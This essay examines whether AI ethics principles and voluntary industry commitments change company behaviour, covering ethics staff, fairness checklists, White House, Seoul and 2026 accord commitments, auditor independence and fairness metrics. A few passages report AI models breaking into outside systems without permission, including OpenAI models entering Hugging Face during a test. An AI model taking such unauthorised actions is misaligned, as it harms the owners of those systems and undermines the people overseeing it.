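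In 2010, Jennifer Kish-Gephart, David Harrison and Linda Klebe Treviño pooled more than 30 years of research in a meta-analysis, which combines the numerical results of many studies. They examined having a code of conduct separately from enforcing it. Having a code made no detectable difference to unethical choices, but employees made fewer of them in organisations that enforced their code. *Good apples in good barrels* cautions that the enforcement finding rests on a limited number of studies. Researchers also disagree about whether having a code makes a difference. A doctoral dissertation that pooled studies relevant to corporate crime found that codes, enforcement and support from top management all improve decisions.

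In *Toward Effective Codes*, Kaptein (2011) later tried to measure the separate contributions of a code's content, how often and how well the company communicated it, and whether senior and local managers built it into the organisation. Together, these factors explained 32% of the variation in the unethical behaviour that employees observed. A code alone explained very little, and under some conditions it made things worse. While 32% is a lot for research on human behaviour, it is a correlation and doesn't establish that good code programmes produce good conduct, since well-run companies may have both.

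Even enforcement may not change the behavior of the people who most need it. The philosopher John Ladd objected in 1985 that those who need a code won't follow it, and the rest already know what to do. *Good apples in good barrels: Conscientious people are more responsive to code enforcement* partly supports him. But Ladd assumed that good people always know what to do, and an engineer who wants to build a fair hiring tool may not know how.

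### Why ethics staff lose arguments

Principles may be hard to enforce from inside an AI company. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 people, mostly current or former ethics workers at technology companies. The ethics workers struggled to get their recommendations adopted, even though their colleagues were generally friendly and said they wanted to help. The reasons had little to do with anyone's values.

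Ethics workers lacked the authority to stop a launch. Product managers controlled the time and money, and senior managers seldom intervened for the ethics team. One former engineer said that sometimes no vice-president would support the ethics team in "getting in the way of somebody's product launch". Ethics workers had to persuade each product team separately, and the outcome depended on who was on it. Under the test for symbolic ethics offices, an ethics team in this position would count as easy to do without. Ali and colleagues also interviewed a director at a large company who had never consulted its fairness team and saw no need to. Academics had publicly criticised that company several times for racial bias in its algorithms.

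Product teams often consulted the ethics staff too late, for example after training a model but before releasing it. A team that learns at that point that its hiring model rejects good applicants over 50 may have to collect new data, retrain the model and miss its launch date. A year earlier, the same warning might only have changed which data the team bought. Interviewees reported much better experiences when teams consulted them during design. So some of the resistance that looks like indifference to ethics is annoyance at learning about problems when they are hard to fix.

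Companies also judged teams by measures such as revenue and monthly users, and promotions depended on those measures. An intern at a company that depended on user engagement had the job of showing when it should slow its platform down to prevent harm. To convince anyone, he needed strong evidence that the company would lose more money by not acting, and he never saw evidence that strong. Some ethics workers adapted by changing their vocabulary. One rarely said "fairness" or "ethics" to product teams and instead offered to help them "make a better product". That can work when a fairer product is also commercially better, but otherwise it gives the team no reason to act.

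Vagueness also caused trouble. When an ethics worker recommended software for measuring fairness, engineers asked, "What's the threshold? Is it 80%? 85%?" They may have been willing to comply, but often nobody could give them a specific criterion to meet.

Frequent reorganisations made all of this worse. The intern had three bosses in three months, and ethics workers who relied on personal relationships had to start again whenever a team broke up.

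The 25 people interviewed may not be representative. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, and many refused because of confidentiality agreements or advice from company lawyers. People with frustrating jobs may have been more willing to talk. But the interviews are consistent with an earlier study that Ali and colleagues cite, in which 80% of the algorithm auditors surveyed had made recommendations that nobody carried out.

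### Can a checklist help?

A checklist seems a natural remedy because it can raise the question early and require someone on the team to answer it. Madaio, Stark and colleagues designed one with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies (*Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*, 2020). They began with 14 interviews, then held workshops where practitioners marked which items would be easy or hard to carry out.

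The draft checklist covered six stages, from first imagining a system to updating it after launch, with six to fourteen items at each stage. One item was to define the team's fairness criteria, and another was to assess them. The checklist didn't supply the criteria, so a team could complete it honestly after choosing an undemanding standard.

The practitioners reported that fairness work mostly depended on passionate individuals. They hoped a checklist would give these people backing, since it is easier to point to a required step than to insist on a personal concern. They also expected a checklist to fail if it didn't fit the way teams already worked or if managers didn't support it. These predictions are well informed, but we can't learn from them whether a checklist ever changed a product.

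Other industries have more experience with checklists. Airlines had used them for decades when a series of crashes in the 1980s prompted researchers to study how pilots used them. Pilots skipped or combined items when they thought other checks covered them. Aircraft manufacturers had often written the lists, and airlines seldom adapted them to their own procedures. The researchers recommended, among other things, that one pilot read each item aloud and the other confirm it. Surgeons at first refused to use checklists, and later studies found that hospitals benefited more from them when staff had helped write them.

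Madaio and colleagues think structural engineering is a better model for AI checklists than aviation. Pilots mostly use checklists to remember known steps, whereas engineers also use them to make sure the right people have met and discussed what could go wrong with a building. Nobody knows in advance every way a chatbot could be unfair, so a list of yes-or-no questions could turn a difficult judgement into paperwork. But the engineering model is easy to satisfy, because a team can hold the meeting, tick the box and release the product unchanged.

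A checklist also has to suit the product, and general-purpose ones often lack the detail a team needs. *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, a follow-up study by Madaio, Chen and colleagues, looked at how practitioners would adapt a fairness checklist. That adapting may not be anyone's job. Deng, Yildirim and colleagues (2023) found practitioners going beyond their job descriptions to explain fairness to colleagues in other roles and agree on how to evaluate it. Here too, the work may stop when the volunteer changes teams.

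### What has changed since

Ali and colleagues did their fieldwork around 2022, before the boom in chatbots, and Madaio and colleagues published their study in 2020. The review by Deng and colleagues shows progress since 2019. Practitioners know more about the risks, and companies have made the work more professional and routine and use more toolkits and guidelines. But practitioners still lack training and organisational support, and the tools often don't fit their products. Of the 161 studies reviewed, 130 included participants from the United States and only nine included anyone from Asia.

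Ethics workers described product managers as the people with power, but product managers didn't see themselves as gatekeepers. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (Smith, Luka and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 25 product managers and a survey of 303 people in similar jobs who use or build generative AI. (Mittelstadt, a co-author, had argued in 2019 that principles alone guarantee nothing.) The product managers interviewed thought their role was to uphold standards that more senior people had set. They could take small steps on their own, such as reviewing outputs or protecting private data, but they needed the organisation's backing to run an audit or delay a launch.

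The same survey contains some of the best evidence in favour of written principles. Where a company had principles and committed leaders, some responsible practices were up to 14 times more likely. The effect may be smaller than that sounds, because Smith and colleagues used logistic regression, which normally produces ratios of odds rather than of probabilities. If 20% of product managers at companies without principles follow a practice, the odds are 0.25. Multiplying by 14 gives odds of 3.5, or a probability of about 78%, which is roughly four times the original 20%.

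Even a fourfold difference would be large. But the respondents described their own behaviour, and product managers who say their company has principles may be inclined to say they follow them. Companies with principles may also differ in other ways, such as having more money for audits. The result fits the older research on company codes better than it fits the ACM experiment. The two are easy to reconcile, because McNamara and colleagues gave developers a text but no employer who expected them to follow it, while Smith's survey asked about the principles of the respondents' own employers.

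*Ethics by Configuration* (October 2026) examined developers' written instructions to AI coding agents, programs that write and change software, rather than self-reports. It analysed 40,079 public instruction files from 8,893 software projects and found statements related to ethics in 39.4% of the files and 61.5% of the projects. These statements were mostly about accountability, transparency, privacy and reliability. Many developers therefore do turn something like a principle into a concrete rule.

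In a closer reading of 702 passages from the rules, accountability mostly meant that the agent had to stop and ask for human approval. Fairness mainly meant making software accessible to disabled people or adapting it to other languages, and no passage dealt with discrimination. Most rules concerned the people working on the software rather than its users or society. Developers plausibly write rules to protect themselves, for example from an agent that deletes their files, but need someone else to ask how their software affects other people, such as an applicant it rejects. The rule files don't show whether the agents obeyed or where the developers got their rules, so published AI principles may have had nothing to do with them.

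### When principles help people object

A written principle can be useful to employees even if it never persuades a manager by itself. It lets them object that a project breaks the company's own published rule, which is harder to dismiss than a personal dislike of the project.

In May 2024, nearly 200 staff at Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, signed a letter urging Google to end its contracts with military organisations. They argued that this work went against the company's AI Principles, which gave people who worked on different projects, and perhaps had different politics, a common text to appeal to. In response, an executive told staff that DeepMind wouldn't design or deploy AI for weapons or mass surveillance. But Google didn't end the contracts, and nine months after the letter it removed its list of banned applications, so anyone writing the same letter today would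 find less in the principles to support it.

The case shows that principles can help employees speak up, but it doesn't show that principles change what the company does. The Google employees who opposed Project Maven in 2018 won before the company had any AI Principles, because managers were afraid of losing staff.

Employees can also object more safely when there is a procedure for it. OpenAI's framework for handling dangerous capabilities lets any employee report a possible violation, and the company promises to track and investigate reports. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave the framework only 25% for speak-up culture, because the framework itself guarantees neither anonymity nor protection from retaliation. An ethics worker interviewed by Ali and colleagues had started the AI ethics work at his company, but left because of that kind of gap. He expected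 that if a serious problem came up near a launch, he would be the one to see it and would have to become a whistle-blower, and he realised nothing would protect him.

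## Do AI companies keep voluntary commitments to governments?

Since 2023, AI companies have made several sets of public promises to governments. These promises are voluntary, so breaking one carries no legal penalty of its own. The most careful check so far examined promises that 16 companies made to the White House and found public evidence of compliance for only about half of them.

### What the companies promised in 2023

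Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed in July 2023. Eight more companies, among them Nvidia, IBM and Adobe, joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. All of them made essentially the same eight commitments:

1. Have people inside and outside the company attack its models to find dangers ("red-teaming").
2. Share information about risks with other companies and with governments.
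3. Protect the weights of unreleased models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model.
4. Reward outsiders who report flaws.
5. Help people recognise AI-made sound and images, for example with watermarks.
6. Publish reports on what models can do, where they fail and what they are suitable for.
7. Prioritise research on risks to society, including bias and loss of privacy.
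8. Use AI to help with society's greatest challenges.

The document was three pages long, and no official had the job of checking whether companies followed it. It was also unclear which models it covered. The July version covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, so a company whose next model fell just short of OpenAI's GPT-4 had promised nothing about that model. The September version covered any model more powerful than the company's own best.

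### Turning one commitment into four questions

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the commitments didn't specify how much a company had to do to keep them. To score the companies, they broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, each tied to a phrase in the original text. They call these questions indicators, though they work more like operational criteria.

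In the seventh commitment, companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", advancing safety research and privacy, protecting children and managing risks proactively. Wang and colleagues made all of these into indicators except managing risks proactively.

| Indicator | Companies credited, of 16 | Something that earned or failed to earn credit | What is still vague |
|---|---|---|---|
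| Does the company empower its trust and safety teams? | 2 | Amazon trains employees on fairness and privacy, which was not enough | How much money or authority a team needs |
| Does it advance AI safety research? | 12 | Adobe's research on fairness did not count | What "safety" covers |
| Does it take steps to advance privacy? | 10 | Amazon's published research on privacy in AI-generated text counted | Whether research makes up for a product that collects more data |
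| Does it take steps to protect children? | 11 | Meta's partnership with two child-protection organisations counted | Whether harm elsewhere in the company cancels the credit |

Wang and colleagues made the first question the most demanding. A company had to identify a trust and safety team, and its documents had to indicate that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Only Google and Inflection passed.

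The other three questions are much easier to satisfy because almost any constructive step counts. Meta got its point for protecting children even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Wang and colleagues knew about this conflict, but the White House had set no standard for how much protection was enough. They doubt that commitments this broad mean much.

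Their scoring also gives a rough measure of how vague the questions remained. Two of the researchers scored every company separately and gave the same answer in 363 of 480 cases, or 75.6%. But two people who each said yes to a random 53% of the questions, the share of yeses in the final scores, would agree about half the time by luck. A standard correction, Cohen's kappa, gives the share of the remaining distance that the two scorers covered:

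(0.756 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) ≈ 0.51

The raters' agreement was about halfway between chance and perfect, and they were colleagues refining the criteria together, so strangers would probably have agreed less. The 30 questions are a big improvement on the original text, but informed people would still disagree on many of them.

### How the companies scored

A company's overall score is the share of the 30 questions it passed. OpenAI scored highest with 25 (83%), Apple scored lowest with 4 (13%), and the average was 53%.

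That method gives every question equal weight, so commitments that produced more questions count for more. Public reporting produced seven questions and rewards for reporting flaws produced two, so public reporting affects the total three and a half times as much, although nobody decided it was that much more important. Wang and colleagues also averaged each company's scores across the eight commitments, which gives each commitment equal weight.

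| Company | Every question counts equally | Every commitment counts equally |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 85% |
| Anthropic | 80% | 77% |
| Google | 77% | 72% |
| Microsoft | 73% | 74% |
| Nvidia | 50% | 42% |
| Apple | 13% | 11% |
| Average of all 16 | 53% | 49% |

The choice moves the average by four points and puts Microsoft ahead of Google, but it hardly changes the overall picture.

Some companies also got points for a commitment that didn't apply to them. The commitment on AI-made sound and images had by far the highest average, 92%, partly because eight of the 16 companies didn't make models that produce either. Anthropic, for instance, got all four points by default. If we leave those questions out for the eight companies, the overall average drops from 53% to 50%.

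Companies did worst on protecting model weights. In the paper's text, the average score was 17% and 11 companies scored zero. A chart in the same paper shows an average of 23% and ten zeros, because it lists Palantir, a data-analysis company, at 100% instead of zero. Both averages are below the next-lowest, which was 34% for rewarding people who report flaws.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, a safety-focused industry association of leading developers, took the top six places. They averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the rest. Companies that signed in July 2023 also did much better than those that signed in September, although both groups had more than 15 months to act. Wang and colleagues suspect the commitments suited the first group's business better. Some September signatories, for example, had promised to protect the weights of models they mostly didn't build.

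### What a zero or a one means

Wang and colleagues used only documents that the companies had published by 31 December 2024, not leaks or press reports, and they looked mainly at each company's flagship model. But only the sixth commitment required companies to publish anything, so a score of zero can mean that a company did nothing or that it did the work and did not disclose it.

Silence is a particularly plausible explanation for low scores on model weights, because describing defences in detail helps thieves. Sometimes a zero reflects only a document's wording. Anthropic, for example, missed a point because its policy discussed tools for managing access but didn't specifically say that the company restricted access to weights. Still, for each of the three questions on weights, at least one company had published enough to pass, so others could probably say more without much danger.

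A score of one is weak evidence that the commitments worked, because the company might have done the same thing without them. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, but they also do this to advertise the models. Several had been working on a shared standard for labelling the origin of images since 2021, two years before the White House asked. To estimate the effect of the commitments, a researcher would have to compare the companies' behaviour after signing with their earlier behaviour and with that of similar companies that never signed.

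Companies' own claims are even less reliable. Meta said it had kept its promise to share information by publishing material about its models, but Wang and colleagues gave credit only for sharing beyond what was already public. Salesforce cited its program of rewards for people who report software flaws, but did not say whether the program covered its AI systems. Anthropic did better by publishing a page that lists each of its commitments beside the action it took, so anyone can dispute a particular entry.

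The scores are also a weak measure of how safe a company is, because a company could pass 25 of the 30 questions and still fail the most important one. OpenAI came first, but in July 2026 its models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, relays a New York Times report that months earlier OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about its models' cybersecurity. One of the five questions OpenAI had failed was whether it empowered its trust and safety teams. That may be a coincidence, as the scores were 18 months old by then and the worried staff may have worked outside those teams.

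### Did companies keep the Seoul commitments?

The next large set of promises was easier to check. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Some had already made commitments to the White House, while the new signatories included xAI, Samsung, France's Mistral AI and China's Zhipu. Each company promised to publish a frontier safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each framework had to set thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable, and the company promised not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep its risks below them.

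Four more companies signed later, bringing the total to 20. Twelve of them had published frameworks by 2025, so a majority kept the promise that was easiest to verify. Some published just before the deadline or missed it. xAI had published only a draft by the Paris deadline. It said the final version would follow within three months, but took about six.

The quality of the frameworks was much worse. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* graded all twelve on 65 criteria, mostly adapted from safety-critical industries, and the scores ranged from 8% to 35%. These scores suggest that companies could meet the deadline with a fairly thin document. They don't prove that any company broke its commitment, because the criteria are stricter than anything the companies agreed to in Seoul.

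The companies had also promised to be open about their testing, but they and their critics could disagree about what that promise meant. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public in March 2025 but did not publish any safety information about it until weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google said it was honouring them, and had earlier described the March version as experimental. A definition of "release" in the Seoul text would have settled most of this dispute.

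Evidence from 2026 is less complete. Anthropic openly loosened its framework in February, and the Seoul text lets each company choose its own thresholds. A company can therefore comply with the wording of the commitments by changing its framework before a model exceeds the old threshold. Outsiders can at least see the change, as they could when Google dropped its weapons pledge.

### The Joint Commitment of September 2026

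President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed a new set of promises on 29 September 2026. The document is called both the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's new term for AI. It has one page of text and one page of signatures.

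Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four points. Companies that train and deploy the most advanced models should have:

1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. The controls should cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should stop models from breaking into other systems.
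2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company fixes problems.

The clause about breaking in is a response to recent incidents. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models got into outside systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed incidents.

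Trump called the accord "morally binding", and CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026) quotes a comparison to a constitution in its headline. The accord creates no legal requirements, and the White House announced no way to enforce it. So "morally binding" can only mean that the companies ought to keep their word and that others may fairly blame them if they don't, which is true of any promise, including the ones from 2023.

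It was unclear how much the companies had promised. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* calls the safeguards sensible but objects that the text rests on the words "believe" and "should". A company can believe that developers should hire auditors without hiring one itself. Mascellino reads the text more generously, as committing the signatories to the measures whether or not they become law.

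### What can anyone check by the deadlines?

The companies cleared up part of this on 3 December, when they met the administration's AI task force and agreed on dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists five commitments from the White House's statement.

| Commitment | Date | What outsiders could settle | What they couldn't |
|---|---|---|---|
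| Form an internal team to monitor model safety | 31 December 2026 | Whether a team exists | Whether it can stop or delay anything |
| Hire an external auditor | 31 December 2026 | Whether a contract exists | Whether the auditor is independent, and what it may examine |
| Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 | Whether the company announced one | Whether the plan is good enough |
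| Have minimum internal standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 | Whether written standards exist, if the company shows them | How high the minimum is |
| Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance | 31 January 2027 | Whether the committee met | Whether a company that held no meeting had aimed to |

This is an improvement because "The company will hire an external auditor by 31 December" is nearly an operational criterion, whereas "companies should have auditors" was closer to an opinion. Of the five, the announcement of a roadmap is the easiest to check because it has to be public.

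The verb matters most in the last row, where each company "will aim to" have its committee meet by the end of January, according to a Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. A company whose committee first meets in June could still say it kept this commitment, because it had aimed for January.

Suppose a company gives four existing employees the title of safety monitoring team on 30 December. It signs a contract with a consultancy to review one control on one model, with no due date for the report, and posts a one-page "Roadmap". In January it writes down its existing practices as its minimum standard, and its board committee meets for half an hour. The company has now met all five deadlines without changing any decision about any model. Stan notes that nothing sets a deadline for the auditors to finish, so the contract could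 run for years.

A sincere company could meet the same deadlines with a team of 50 and an auditor who reads everything. Checking the deadlines will identify companies that do nothing at all, but it won't distinguish between these two companies.

The clause on breaking into other systems is more promising because it concerns what models do rather than which committees a company has. It is usually possible to establish whether a model entered somebody's network without permission. Outsiders can use the clause only if companies report incidents. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that in October the task force told companies to do so. The task force also warned that failure to take responsibility "will not be tolerated".

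Wang and colleagues had recommended that future commitments be precise, fit the companies that make them, and allow the public to verify them. The 2026 accord does fairly well on fit, since it addresses only companies that train and deploy frontier models, and the December dates made it more precise. It does worst on verification, because the auditor and the internal team report to the company's board, which has no obvious reason to publish bad news.

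### Who counts as an independent auditor?

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to assess a developer, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. The gap is real, although Desai's firm sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from rules that favour accredited firms.

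Desai gives the example of a firm that helps design a developer's controls and later audits them. If the controls are bad, the firm has to criticise its own work. Since 2002, American law has barred auditors of listed companies from designing their clients' financial systems, but the accord has no such rule. Desai proposes that assessors disclose their commercial relationships before they start, use defined criteria and submit their work to outside review.

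Disclosure may not be enough if the company still chooses and pays its auditor. Good evidence comes from a pollution experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, published by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan in 2013. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. Under the usual system, auditors routinely reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figure was above it. For a random half of the factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a factory falsely, and the factories cut their pollution.

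AI companies differ from Indian factories in many ways. Smokestack emissions are easier to measure than a model's intentions, and the factories faced a regulator who could punish them. But every auditor in Gujarat was formally independent and many still gave false readings, so the word "independent" in the accord offers little protection by itself. The six companies could fix this without breaking their promise by paying into a common fund and letting a third party assign the auditors.

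Expertise is a separate problem. According to Desai, people who test models know how the models behave and how to attack them, while professional auditors know how to examine a company's records and management, and neither group can automatically judge everything. Rival developers have plenty of technical expertise. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Musk proposed in September that companies test each other's models before release. Rivals wouldn't be tempted to flatter each other as a paid consultant might be, but they would have a commercial reason to find fault, and each would let competitors inspect its newest product.

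Rubio-Licht also describes two alternatives. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed an industry body, modelled on the one that oversees American stockbrokers, that would test models before release. Amodei has proposed placing outside evaluators inside companies and giving them nearly the same access as employees. That access would help in the invented example, where the auditor is honest but has a narrow contract and sees only one control.

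Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, told Rubio-Licht two weeks before the signing that outside testers can't change companies' behaviour by themselves. Bogen also wants measurement standards, a way to tell affected outsiders about failed checks, and a duty to fix what the testers find. Under the accord, the board committee should make sure problems get fixed, but the board also answers to shareholders who may want the product released.

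### Is a voluntary promise enough?

Supporters of the accord mostly present it as a beginning. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta told reporters "this is a start", in Duball's account, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia saw no conflict between innovation and safety. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), from the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the framework in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation, but warns that it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

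Speed is probably the best argument for voluntary commitments. The first deadlines fall three months after the signing, whereas the EU's rules for high-risk AI, proposed in 2021, still don't apply. Congress has passed nothing comparable, and Duball reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson considers its earlier AI proposals obsolete. Companies can also try different controls under a voluntary scheme, and legislators can later copy the ones that work. The accord acknowledges that its measures may eventually become law.

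Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that the accord leaves companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that the accord needs binding enforcement or federal oversight. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, whom Duball quotes, goes further and wants legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers. Some state laws already make a developer's published safety framework binding, but the accord doesn't rely on them.

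The Council on Foreign Relations puts the disagreement in terms of incentives, arguing that the pledge won't slow anyone down until safety failures cost more than racing ahead pays. A company that cares only about money will keep an expensive promise if

chance of exposure × cost of exposure > cost of keeping the promise

Suppose a safety review would cost a company $300 million by delaying a model, and being caught skipping the review would cost it $500 million in lost customers. If outsiders have a 20% chance of finding out, skipping the review has an expected cost of $100 million, so the company skips it. If an auditor publishes its findings and raises the chance to 80%, the expected cost rises to $400 million, so the company does the review. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a promise could change a company's decision without a fine, if outsiders are likely enough to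 find out when it is broken.

If releasing first is worth $2 billion and exposure would cost $500 million, even the certainty of exposure won't deter a company. The case for self-regulation is strongest when commitments have modest costs, such as hiring a safety team or paying an auditor. A company about to lose its lead to a competitor would need a much stronger reason to wait, and the only additional reason under the accord is the company's promise to the president.

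## How is a principle turned into a test, and what can still go wrong?

The researchers who scored the White House commitments first had to write 30 questions of their own. Others have developed general methods for turning a principle into a test, and New York City has gone further by making employers publish the results of one. The city's experience shows that employers can easily avoid a test and that a good result may mean little.

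### From a value to an observation

*From Principles to Practice* (2020), by the AI Ethics Impact Group, presents one of the clearest methods, the VCIO model, named after the initials of its four levels. The German engineering association VDE and the foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung led the group.

| Level | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Value | States a general ethical concern | Transparency |
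| Criterion | Defines when a system fulfils or violates the value | The developer discloses where its data came from |
| Indicator | Gives a sign of whether the system meets the criterion | Has the developer documented the data's origin? |
| Observable | Records how far it has done so | Anything from a full log of all training and operating data to no log at all |

The criterion in the table is still fairly vague, because a developer could "disclose" its data in one sentence or in a thousand pages. It becomes operational once somebody chooses the lowest acceptable answer, such as a full log. The group deliberately leaves that choice to regulators and buyers. It proposes a label, like the energy label on a fridge, that would rate an AI system on six values. A separate five-class scale ranks uses by how much harm they could do and how much people depend on the decision. A regulator could then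 demand higher ratings for riskier uses, and in the top class nobody should use automated decisions.

No one can get from the top of the table to the bottom by logic alone. In the group's example, everybody wants a lake to have good water quality, but people who drink from it want less phosphate than people who fish there, because phosphate supports the fish. A chemist can measure the phosphate precisely but can't tell whether the level is good until somebody decides what the lake is for. The group concludes that people have to argue for their choices at every level, including the choice of what to measure.

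In 2025 Martin, Schmidt and Hillerbrand added principles to the model, between values and criteria, because a value describes a desirable state while a principle tells somebody how to act. They tried their version on a robot that surveys radioactive sites and on face-swapping software, and argued that developers must adapt the indicators to each use. The engineering association VDE turned the model into a specification, *VCIO based description of systems for AI trustworthiness characterisation*, with rules for combining the indicators into "trust classes". If those rules simply averaged all the indicators, a developer could make up for poor privacy with good documentation.

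### Do process standards test outcomes?

Many companies follow a general standard for managing AI instead of writing their own tests. The two best-known standards deal mostly with whether an organisation has a process, and much less with the results its AI produces.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. Its four parts are governing AI by assigning responsibilities, mapping where a system will operate and whom it could harm, measuring the risks, and managing them in order of priority. Measuring includes evaluating fairness and documenting the results. But each organisation decides how much risk it will tolerate, and accepting a risk is one of the permitted responses. A company could find that its hiring tool strongly favours men, document the finding, accept the risk and still be following the framework.

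ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, is stricter because outside auditors can certify that a company meets it. The company must have an AI policy, assess risks and effects on people, carry out internal audits, and correct the problems it finds. But the certificate covers the company's management system, not the fairness or accuracy of its products, so two certified companies could sell hiring tools with very different results.

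Process standards have advantages. One text can apply to both a hospital and a bank, and a company that never measures fairness is unlikely to improve it. The AI Ethics Impact Group also thinks processes suit situations where people disagree about which values matter most, but it warns that checking only the process may invite "fig leaf behaviour", especially from large companies with well-staffed compliance departments. It therefore wants requirements for both the process and the system. The EU faces the same choice in its unfinished technical standards.

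### Fairness as a ratio

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and a hiring tool selects 50 of the men and 30 of the women. The value is fairness, and the employer's criterion is that the tool shouldn't put either sex at a large disadvantage. A common indicator is the impact ratio, which divides each group's selection rate by the rate of the most successful group:

impact ratio for women = 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.6

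Under the "four-fifths rule" in US federal guidelines for employers, a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence that a selection method harms a group. The tool falls below that threshold and would have to select ten more women to reach it. The rule doesn't define discrimination in law, however, and *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) quotes the federal agency for equal employment calling it "merely a rule of thumb". A low ratio is a reason to investigate, and the employer can still defend its method by showing that it is necessary for the job.

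The ratio can also mislead. If only ten men and ten women had applied and the tool had selected five and three, the ratio would still be 0.6, but a difference of two people could easily be luck. With 100 in each group and the same selection rates, chance alone would produce a gap this large less than 1% of the time. If the tool selected 90 of 100 men and 72 of 100 women, it would pass with a ratio of exactly 0.8, even though it rejected women almost three times as often as men.

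### Why the choice of measure is an ethical choice

The impact ratio takes no account of who would be good at the job. An employer might prefer to check that the tool is equally accurate for both groups, which sounds like a technical matter. But in 2017 the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed that there are several kinds of equal accuracy and that a tool usually can't have all of them. Her proof rests on an identity, an equation that is always true:

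FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × (1−FNR)

For a hiring tool, the terms mean:

- *p*, the base rate, is the share of a group's applicants who would do the job well.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of the tool's recommended applicants who would do it well.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of good applicants whom the tool rejects.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of poor applicants whom the tool recommends.

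Suppose the tool has a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2 for each of two groups of 100 applicants. In group A, 50 applicants would do the job well, and in group B, 20 would.

Group A: 0.5/0.5 × 0.2/0.8 × 0.8 = 0.20

Group B: 0.2/0.8 × 0.2/0.8 × 0.8 = 0.05

Counting the people shows why.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would do the job well | 50 | 20 |
| Would do it badly | 50 | 80 |
| Good applicants the tool recommends | 40 | 16 |
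| Poor applicants the tool recommends | 10 | 4 |
| All applicants the tool recommends | 50 | 20 |
| False positive rate | 10 of 50 (20%) | 4 of 80 (5%) |

A recommendation is equally reliable in both groups, since four in five of the people recommended would do well. Good applicants in both groups also have the same 80% chance of being recommended. But a poor applicant from group A is four times as likely to be recommended as one from group B. This gap can arise without anyone designing it, because if the base rates differ and the tool recommends some poor applicants, groups with equal PPV and FNR must have different false positive rates.

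The tool also fails the four-fifths rule badly, with an impact ratio of 0.4. The employer could pass by selecting 40 people from group B, but at least half of them would do the job poorly. Or it could select only 25 people from group A. If four in five of those were good, the tool would reject 30 of the group's 50 good applicants.

The employer will probably care most about PPV, the share of selected applicants who are qualified, because it has to work with the people it hires. A qualified applicant will care about the chance of being wrongly rejected. Someone who thinks group B has fewer qualified applicants because its members went to worse schools may want similar selection rates, so that the tool doesn't pass the disadvantage on. They can use statistics to measure the trade-offs, but not to decide whose interest should come first.

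The answer can also change from one use to another. Chouldechova was writing about COMPAS, software that American courts used to predict whether defendants would commit another crime. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants in a Florida county who did not reoffend, 45% of Black people but only 23% of white people had received a higher-risk rating. The company that sold the software replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both races. Both calculations were roughly right. A false positive from COMPAS could help keep somebody in jail, while one from a hiring tool gives somebody an interview they probably shouldn't have had. The argument for equal false positive rates is therefore much stronger for COMPAS than for the hiring tool.

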